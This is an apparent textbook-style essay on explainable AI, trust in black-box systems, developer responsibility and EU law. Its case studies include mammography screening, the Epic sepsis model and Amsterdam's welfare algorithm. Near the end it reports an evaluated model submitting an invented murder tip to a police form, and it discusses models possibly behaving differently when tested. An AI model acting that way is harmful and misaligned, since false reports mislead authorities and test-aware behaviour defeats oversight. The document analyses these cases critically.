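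The jurors also voted without knowing whether a system would ever judge them wrongly, so they could reasonably want as few errors as possible. Someone the system has already judged wrongly gets no benefit from its low error rate and needs a way to have the decision changed. Both views are legitimate, and a lender or hospital has to deal with people in both positions.

Interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes on many tabular datasets, so engineers often don't have to choose between accuracy and explainability. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed this trade-off. When a black box is more accurate, a lender can keep it and still give people counterfactual explanations.

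When engineers must choose between accuracy and explainability, the better choice for the people judged depends on how many errors they can get corrected. Suppose a black box refuses 400 creditworthy applicants a year and an interpretable model refuses 450. The interpretable model leaves fewer of them without a loan only if its explanations get more than 50 extra refusals reversed, or about 11% of its mistakes. A lender might manage that if many of the mistakes came from wrong records and its staff were willing to fix them. It would have little chance if most of the applicants had accurate records that looked bad, because they can't prove in advance that they would repay the loan.

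This may also explain the jurors' votes better than a general preference for accuracy or explanations. A job applicant can use an explanation to correct a CV or gain a missing qualification, while a stroke patient can't check a brain scan, and by the time anyone explains a wrong diagnosis, it may be too late to treat the stroke.

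## Can a system deserve trust without being explainable?

A patient who can't check a brain scan has to rely on evidence that the system reading it is usually right. For some systems, that evidence is strong enough to justify trust even if nobody can explain how they reach their answers. But it has to come from the same version of the software doing the same task on similar cases, and it can't rule out failures too rare to turn up in a test.

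### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required the kind of explanation people now demand from AI. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They could also see that lithium stabilised mood, and they have used it for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

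London adds that doctors have done a lot of harm by trusting a good explanation more than a trial. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. A series of trials later showed that this theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene developed more cancer and died more often. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail, even though researchers had a theory of how they would work.

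London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", since a less accurate model misses disease and sends healthy people for needless tests. He would instead have regulators restrict each system to specific tasks it has been shown to do well. Developers would test it on several datasets and then in trials against standard care, and audits would continue after its release. In the pneumonia case, he thinks the mistake would have been to use the network for a decision nobody had validated it to make.

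Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the failures of explanation tools, which they think can mislead doctors about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* points out that many AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are black boxes. If a rule required explanations for those devices, the explanations would in practice be post-hoc.

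These last two arguments have little force against a model that people can read directly. London's argument does apply to such models, but only where they are less accurate than the alternative, and on many tabular datasets they are at least as accurate.

### Belief without insight

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a system can deserve trust without being explainable, based on a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if the doctor doesn't know how the process works.

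A short run of good results could be luck, however. Suppose two systems have each chosen the right chemotherapy dose for nine patients out of ten, but one is right 90% of the time in the long run and the other only 60%. Their records look the same, and only the first gives a doctor good reason to believe the next result. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators that help to tell such systems apart:

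- developers have compared the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data;
- researchers have checked that its results don't depend on some artificial feature of the model;
- it has a history of successes and failures in use;
- experts have judged it and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't justify trust in an algorithm. If a second algorithm explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to heatmaps, but not to additive models, which need no second algorithm to explain them. Durán and Jongsma seem unsure how far to take the argument. They say their theory does not require transparency, but later they add transparency to its indicators and call it "necessary, although not sufficient".

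Being justified in believing an algorithm's output doesn't settle what to do about it. In one published example, a reliable algorithm reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and neither has to doubt the algorithm. Explaining the algorithm wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about which risk to run. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between belief and action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find parts of the argument for trusting reliable black-box algorithms compelling, but still see reasons for fear.

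### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A test covers only cases like the ones in it. If a system makes no serious mistakes in n randomly chosen cases, its true rate of serious mistakes is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence). If a medical system makes none in 3,000 patients, for example, its true rate is probably below about one in 1,000. But if 1% of patients have some unusual condition, the test will have included only about 30 of them, and the system could make serious mistakes on nearly 10% of such patients without making any in the test. For a kind of patient who was not in the test at all, the result sets no limit on the error rate. Someone who could read the model might notice that it treats these patients strangely.

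A drug also stays the same from year to year, while a company can replace a model overnight with a software update. Even if the model doesn't change, the hospital may buy new scanners or start to see different patients. London recommends continued auditing, which works as long as the hospital hears about the update and has time to test it.

The hardest problem for defenders of testing is the leaked variable, an input that reveals the answer in old records but won't be available when doctors need a prediction. A model that relies on one will pass every test built from those records. A better test would expose the leak, but someone has to suspect it before designing that test, and reading the model is one of the quickest ways to become suspicious.

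Reading the model doesn't always expose a flaw, though. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, but a data leak can look medically plausible. A doctor who saw that antibiotics raised a patient's predicted risk of sepsis might well have found that reasonable.

How much explainability matters depends on what the system may do by itself. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

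### A randomised trial of AI in mammography

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI for breast cancer screening much as researchers test drugs. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported its main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and it marked suspicious areas.

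The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
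| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and AI narrowly met this standard. The trial does not establish that AI reduces these cancers by 12%, although ecancer reports that it does. The evidence is better for two other benefits. Radiologists found a larger share of the cancers at screening with AI (p = 0.031), and an earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced screen-reading work by 44%.

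The larger share of cancers found at screening may overstate the benefit of AI, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers were probably early ones that would have been found later. Some may never have harmed anyone, and treating those would be a harm of the system rather than a benefit.

Still, a Swedish health service has good reason to trust this way of screening, even if no one understands how the AI scores an image. But the trial covered only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. It also tested the whole procedure at once, so it can't show whether the marks on the images helped. A clinic that used the AI without radiologists could not rely on the trial's results.

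### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a form of logistic regression. People can usually interpret such a model, but this one was proprietary.

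Outside researchers got much worse results than Epic had. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in their tests, where 0.5 is guessing. Wong and colleagues list several likely reasons, including the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could raise its score after a doctor had in effect made the diagnosis.

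In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well Epic's sepsis model worked before treatment began, using the records of 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model appeared accurate when evaluators included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatments for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that accuracy fell to 62% on data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The second figure is close to guessing, and it covers the period when a warning would be most useful. An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations, with different workflows,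 had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

This case supports both sides of the dispute. Kamran and colleagues exposed the problem with a well-chosen test, without needing the model's weights. But a published list of inputs would probably have prompted somebody to run that test years earlier, and publishing it would not have made the model less accurate.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, suggests that fixing the first did not require a more readable model. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to follow, yet it did better than the first version at all four health systems where Wong and colleagues compared them. Across 227,091 hospital visits, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 between systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results supported its figures. The second version's AUC was still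 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

The sepsis model still performs differently from one health system to another, unlike a drug that works the same everywhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts to handle. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. All four systems had also adjusted the model to their own past records before using it, so a test at one did not fully test the version used at another.

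Good evidence also has to reach the people who choose the system. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check had the openness that Epic's first model lacked. The city built it to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers were doing by hand. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, confirms that the model was an explainable boosting machine. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and number of past addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model to examine.

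The first version, which the city tested in May 2022, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The developers then gave past cases less weight in training if they involved non-Western applicants who had made errors, and more weight if they involved Western applicants who had. The reweighted model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register listed the bias analysis among the advantages of the approach.

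The city then ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, with a person also reviewing each one. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed attention. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The responsible city official stopped the pilot that November, after the city had spent roughly €500,000.

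The model's readability did not prevent any of this. A curve can show how many points an applicant gets for having had several addresses, but the rate of wrongful flags depends on how many honest people have had several addresses and who they are, which the curve can't show. The internal tests also failed to predict the result, perhaps because the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations of people someone had already singled out. Only the pilot showed how the model would perform on ordinary applicants.

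The city had no fair alternative. Its own analysis had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and after the pilot it went back to relying on them. A better pilot would not have satisfied everyone either. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already objected to the experiment as an intrusion on citizens' rights, and evidence of accuracy doesn't answer that objection.

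### Low risk because of limited ability

Nobody can run a randomised trial to find out whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe, so companies that build the most capable language models have to argue from other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely to pervade the behaviour of the company's models. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The report bases this claim partly on experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones.

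METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

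A model's limited ability is only weak reassurance, because it gives people a reason to think the model couldn't do enormous damage, not a reason to rely on it. This reassurance also gets weaker with every more capable model, and developers are trying to make their models more capable. The evidence for the Swedish mammography system, by contrast, will hold for as long as the system and its patients stay much the same.

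Observed behaviour is also harder to interpret for these models than for a mammography system. A language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas an X-ray looks the same to a classifier whether or not it is part of a test. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. If a model does behave differently under test, the 3/n rule fails because the test cases are no longer a fair sample of real ones, and running more of them won't fix that.

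### What each kind of evidence can establish

A randomised trial can show whether people do better with a system than without it, which is what a patient most needs to know. But uncommon outcomes require very large trials. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% drop in interval cancers like the one in Sweden, researchers would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, and trials are impractical for outcomes that are rarer still.

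An outside audit can correct for a maker's optimism, as the tests of Epic's first model did, but its value depends on what the auditors may see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its next reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

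Monitoring a system in use is the best way to notice that an update or a change in patients has made it worse, but it works only if someone eventually learns the right answers. In mammography that takes about two years, and in welfare, errors in applications that nobody investigates may never be counted. The system can also affect the data used to judge it. Researchers usually identify sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, though sepsis rates did not rise after the new model came into use.

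Engineers who understand how a model reaches its answers can catch a bad reason before anyone gets hurt, and they can see where to test. They can't learn from this how often the model is wrong, or whether it does better than the caseworkers it would replace. Understanding the model would be most valuable for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, because other kinds of evidence are weakest there. But worries about such failures mostly concern large language models, whose calculations people can follow only in fragments, and whose written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer.

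## What are developers responsible for?

Developers are responsible for which model they choose, how they test it and whether they tell others what it can't do. They share this responsibility with their employers and the organisations that use their systems. They may not be able to meet a duty to explain a system to patients or applicants, because few have learned how, and in experiments, instructions and grades did little to help.

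### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a hospital had used the pneumonia network of the 1990s, and a doctor who relied on its score had sent home an asthmatic patient, who then died. Someone who asks whether the developers were responsible could be asking any of four questions:

- Did they help to cause the death? They did if the doctor would have admitted the patient without the score. The doctor and the hospital helped to cause it too.
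- Did their role give them a duty? People who build a system for deciding whom to send home ought to check that it is safe for that purpose, whether or not anyone dies.
- Do they deserve blame? People usually do only if they knew about the danger, or should have known, and could have done something about it.
- Do they have to answer questions? The family and the hospital can demand an account of what the developers did and why, even if it shows that they did nothing wrong.

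A team that skips its tests has failed in its duty even if, by luck, no harm follows. A careful team whose system fails in a way nobody could have expected has helped to cause harm and has to account for it, but doesn't deserve blame. The pneumonia team could not have called such a failure unexpected, because they had already seen the asthma pattern in the rule learner's output.

Developers find it especially hard to answer questions about individual decisions when the system is a black box. They can say why they chose the system and how they tested it, but not why it gave a particular patient a low score.

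### Many hands, and the claim that nobody is to blame

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to find one who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Suppose a patient dies after a sepsis model fails to raise an alert. The supplier can point to the alert threshold the hospital chose, the hospital to the accuracy the supplier reported, and the doctor to the missing alert, and all three may be telling the truth.

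When a supplier and a hospital are both at fault, each may deserve more than a small share of the blame. If the supplier knew its accuracy figures were inflated and the hospital never checked them, both failed completely at something they should have done.

In 2004, Andreas Matthias made the more radical claim that learning systems leave a "responsibility gap", in which they do harm and nobody is to blame. He argued that people deserve blame only for what they can foresee and control, and that blaming a machine makes no sense. A learning system's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code, so neither its programmers nor its users can predict what it will do in a given case.

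Developers' inability to predict whom their model will harm is a weak reason to excuse them. A lender's developers can't predict which creditworthy applicants their model will refuse, but they know it will refuse some, and they can estimate how many. A drunk driver can't predict whom he will hit either, and people still hold him responsible.

Developers who choose a model that nobody can follow can still answer for that choice. The business ethicist Kirsten Martin argued in 2019 that if a company designs an algorithm so that people can't take responsibility within a decision, the company is accountable for the results. How well developers can justify their choice depends on what they gained. On the home-equity credit data, a readable model is as accurate as a black box, so a team that chose the black box would need a reason other than accuracy. On the wing-noise data, the readable model's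 error is much larger, so accuracy alone might justify choosing the black box.

These replies shrink the gap but don't close it. Some failures will surprise even a team that tested thoroughly, and then perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with a drug's rare side effect. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that missing blame is only one of several gaps. Another occurs when nobody can account for a decision to the person it affected. A black box can leave that gap even when everyone agrees who is to blame for the decision.

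### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people often find someone to blame for a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a human operator who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone", because the operator can protect the technology and its maker in the way a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but so were the people who designed a system that depended on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

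*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) describes AI agents that read a bug report, edit several files, update the tests and propose the finished change. The developer who approves the change remains formally responsible for it. Melo argues that this is fair only if the developer has enough control, which can fail in several ways. Developers may stop looking closely at agents that seem reliable. An agent that checks another agent's work may miss the same errors, especially if both run on the same model. A review can also be too rushed to be a real check. Melo cites research in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

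Melo suggests that teams record what an agent proposed, why, on what evidence and who approved it. Melo also suggests letting developers interrupt agents and reverse their actions. These are proposals for researchers to test. Such records could also make it easier to blame the wrong person. For example, a log might show that an engineer approved 200 changes in an afternoon but not who set that pace, which would make the engineer look at fault.

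### What professional codes ask

The two best-known codes for engineers who build AI come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which revised its code in 2018, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which revised its code in 2020. They largely agree:

| Subject | ACM | IEEE |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Work only in areas of competence | Take on tasks only if qualified, or after disclosing one's limitations |
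| Disclosure | Tell the appropriate parties about a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment |
| Foreseeable harm | Take extraordinary care to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems | Put the public's safety, health and welfare first |

The ACM adds that if developers can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must either keep reassessing those risks while people use the system or not deploy it. This is close to a direct reply to Matthias, because it makes unpredictability a reason for more care rather than an excuse. A team could follow both codes with an opaque model if it tested the model properly and was honest about what it didn't know.

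The codes have little force. The ACM can expel a member, but nobody needs to be a member to write software. In 2018 McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Some had to consider the ACM's code as they answered, but this made no detectable difference to their decisions.

### How engineers see their own part

David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for a paper published in 2023. They asked about questions that responsible AI guidelines tell engineers to consider, such as how a system might harm people. The engineers often felt that these questions were not theirs to answer, or that they lacked the power or knowledge to answer them. Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to the way engineers build AI systems from modules that others have made. An engineer who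 works on one module can easily believe that dealing with harm is the job of someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

The belief is partly reasonable. Someone who trains a general image network can't know that a clinic will one day use it to look for eye disease. But that person knows which images the network was trained on, and the clinic probably doesn't. Engineers who can't judge the final use can still pass on what they know. If nobody does, the developer at the end of the chain can't explain the system to anyone.

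### Can developers meet a duty to explain?

Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether written policies lead developers to produce explanations that people can use. Their 194 participants, students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning, each spent about eight hours of homework designing explanations for an imagined low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device would grade a photograph of the eye from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe), and nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Participants received a trained model and a set of images, and had to produce one explanation of the device as a whole and another of a single patient's result.

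The first experiment randomly assigned 124 participants to six groups. Half of the groups received a one-sentence policy from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which asks for plain-language descriptions of a system and clear explanations of its results. The other half received the same sentence and a detailed list of requirements. Within each half, one group read that the policy's purpose was to help people and AI work together, another read that it was to preserve people's dignity, and the third read no purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades.

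The policy's length and purpose made hardly any difference. Participants in every group tended to report the model's accuracy, which only the detailed policy required. They rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, even though both versions of the policy told them to. They seem to have written what came naturally. Many also claimed to have followed requirements they had plainly missed.

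In the second experiment, the other 70 participants all received the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. This time the assignment specified that the general explanation was for nurses and the individual one for patients. Compliance rose on almost every requirement but stayed low on some. Only 20% reported which personal data the device had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. Across both experiments, no explanation complied fully. Only four explanations for patients met the required eighth-grade reading level, and no participant met it in both explanations.

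Nahar and colleagues also judged whether the intended readers could use the explanations, whatever the policy required. The table combines both experiments.

| Problem | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Readers would need to know machine learning | 88% |
| Ignores how the device fits into a patient's care | 66% |
| Patients would need medical knowledge | 22% of those for patients |
| Technically wrong, or unreadable even for experts | 7% of those for patients, 12% of general ones |

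Grading hardly changed the most common problem, which affected 88% of the explanations for patients in the first experiment and 86% in the second. But it led more participants to consider how clinics would use the device, especially in the explanations for nurses. Even participants who only wanted to meet the requirements had to think a little about harm and how to report it.

Nearly all the explanations for patients in the first experiment included a picture of the eye with some areas marked, usually made with LIME or a similar tool. In almost half of the explanations for patients, participants did not say what the marks meant. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Others told nurses that the model was less accurate for some groups of patients, but did not tell them to take more care with those groups.

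A few participants did well. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described what it does to the eye and advised them to see a specialist urgently. Clinicians the researchers had spoken to preferred even less information than these better explanations contained: the result, the personal data behind it, the next step and someone to contact with questions. A developer could supply all of that for a complete black box, without using LIME or SHAP.

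The participants were graduate students, not engineers at a hospital supplier. Most had some experience in data science, and 29% had worked in industry, so Nahar and colleagues consider them representative of people early in their careers. But they could not consult a nurse, a patient or a designer, as a company's team might, and a bad grade is a weaker threat than a fine or a lost contract. On the other hand, they had just had lectures on explainability, which many working engineers never get. The researchers also judged the explanations without asking patients or nurses to read them. The second experiment took place in a different semester and told participants in advance who the readers would be, so grading may not explain all of the difference between the two experiments' results.

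The results therefore provide little evidence about what a well-staffed team can do, but much better evidence against giving an ordinary developer a policy and a deadline and expecting a good explanation. The Norwegian team that built the graph of cerebral palsy risk got further, but it worked with clinicians for 18 months and included two researchers who specialised in explainable AI. Established methods are also scarce. Sporsem and colleagues cite a review that found 30 practices for working out what a system should explain, most of which nobody had evaluated in a real project.

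If people are obliged to do only what they can, few developers are obliged to write good explanations for patients by themselves. They can still recognise that they don't know how, as the codes' rules on competence require, and say so before release. The company controls the budget, so it then has the duty to hire a designer or give the team time with patients.

### A false tip to the police

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit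 submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description.

The tip did little damage. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it never reached the police, who later found it marked as spam. But Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

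Several parties usually share responsibility for an AI system's action, but here Anthropic built the model, wrote its instructions and ran the test. Nobody outside the company asked the model to do anything. The police had only put a form online, and they could not have known that a machine filled it in.

Anthropic had a duty to keep its tests away from people who had not agreed to take part. Whether it deserves blame depends on what it could have foreseen. Many web pages contain forms, and filling one in is an obvious example task, so its staff could have expected the model to do so, even if they could not have predicted a murder tip. They had considered other harmful actions, which counts in their favour but also shows they knew the model might do damage. Their failure to notice for more than two months is harder to excuse, because monitoring is meant to catch problems that the instructions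 don't prevent.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The company also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It could offer only an interpretation of why Claude submitted the forms. Claude "appears" to have been producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though the company said this view might change. Claude's reason for submitting the forms matters for judging how dangerous the model is, but has little bearing on whether Anthropic should have let it submit them.

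If another company had run the same test with Claude, it would have shared responsibility with Anthropic. Anthropic would have had to answer for how readily its model poses as a witness and whether it had warned customers, and the other company for the live connection, the instructions and the unread logs. A better prompt would not have made up for ten weeks without effective monitoring, although the employee who typed the instructions would have been the easiest person to blame.

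### What one engineer can do

An engineer who doesn't control the budget or the release date can still record how the team chose its model. A useful record lists the models the team compared, their scores on the same data, who made the decision and what would change that decision. Writing it takes perhaps an hour and protects the engineer as well as the people affected. If the team never tried a readable model, readers of the record will see that, and someone may then try one.

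Engineers can also describe a system's limits specifically enough for the next person to act on them. A warning that "performance may vary" is too vague for that. The pneumonia team could have written that every patient in its data had received hospital care, so the scores did not show who would be safe at home. Engineers can just as easily add a name and address for reporting problems, yet more than half of Nahar's participants left out a way to report harm even when their grades depended on including one.

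Asking for outside testing is harder, since it costs money and may delay a release. Without it, hospitals may have only the supplier's figures, which were too optimistic for Epic's first sepsis model. After Anthropic disclosed the false tip, Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce said it showed the need for independent verification. Transluce does such verification and so has an interest in promoting it, but the misbehaviour went unnoticed for more than two months, which supports his point.

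An engineer whose warnings are ignored can object in writing to someone with the power to change the decision. In its code, the ACM tells members to report signs of risk. It accepts that they may have to go outside their organisation if its leaders do nothing, but warns that careless reports can also do harm. Many engineers don't feel able to go that far. In 2023, Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. They found that even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve these concerns, because some couldn't risk losing their jobs and others worked for organisations that had good commercial reasons not to listen.

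The last option is to refuse the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but the military carried on with other suppliers. Engineers who expect to be replaced within a week may reasonably decide they can do more good by staying and arguing, especially if nobody else on the team would raise the problem. That reasoning can also justify staying on any project, however bad, so it helps to decide in advance which test result or ignored warning would be reason enough to leave.

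## What does the law require of developers?

The main European and American laws on AI, privacy, lending and product liability require companies to test some systems, disclose their limits and give people reasons for certain decisions. None of these laws bans black-box models outright, but a company that can't find out why its model refused someone may be unable to use the model lawfully, however accurate it is.

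### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as scoring people's credit, screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I lists product safety laws, which extend the high-risk class to AI used in products such as medical devices. The Act calls a developer a "provider". A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both a provider and a deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

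| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, and supply instructions covering its accuracy and known risks |
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee it, overrule it and stop it (Article 26 makes the deployer assign competent people to do so) |
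| 15 | Developer | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and security, and state the accuracy in the instructions |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role, and the main elements of the decision, to an affected person who asks |

Article 13 does not require a readable model. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", which suggests lawmakers expected some systems to lack it. A supplier of the pneumonia network could probably have complied by telling hospitals how many patients died at each risk score, and that every patient in its data had received hospital care.

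Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Developers can't assume that adding an explanation will help, because in several of the experiments with written explanations, people followed more of the system's advice without getting better at catching its mistakes.

Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy, not the highest possible. A lender that chose an additive model over boosted trees that were barely more accurate would be unlikely to breach it. A team might have to justify choosing a readable model whose typical error was a third larger than the alternative's. The Act requires both accuracy and transparency, but lets developers decide how much of one to give up for the other. Those who break these articles will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever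 is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

### When the duties begin

Articles 13, 14 and 15 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that in July the European Commission also had only draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

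Many older systems will be exempt from these duties for longer. A supplier that first sells an opaque credit model in November 2027 can keep selling it after the deadline without meeting Articles 13 to 15, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid redesigns, including ones that would make a model easier to explain.

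Article 86's status is less clear. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and the Act's remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Read literally, the article has given people a right to an explanation since that day. Austria's social affairs ministry had told consumers to expect this right on the same date (Sozialministerium, 2025).

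But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classes them as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. After that, a bank with an older system could point to the exemption for systems whose design hasn't changed, which applies to the whole Act except its prohibitions. A court may eventually reject these arguments, but an applicant who wants an explanation today would do better to rely on data protection law.

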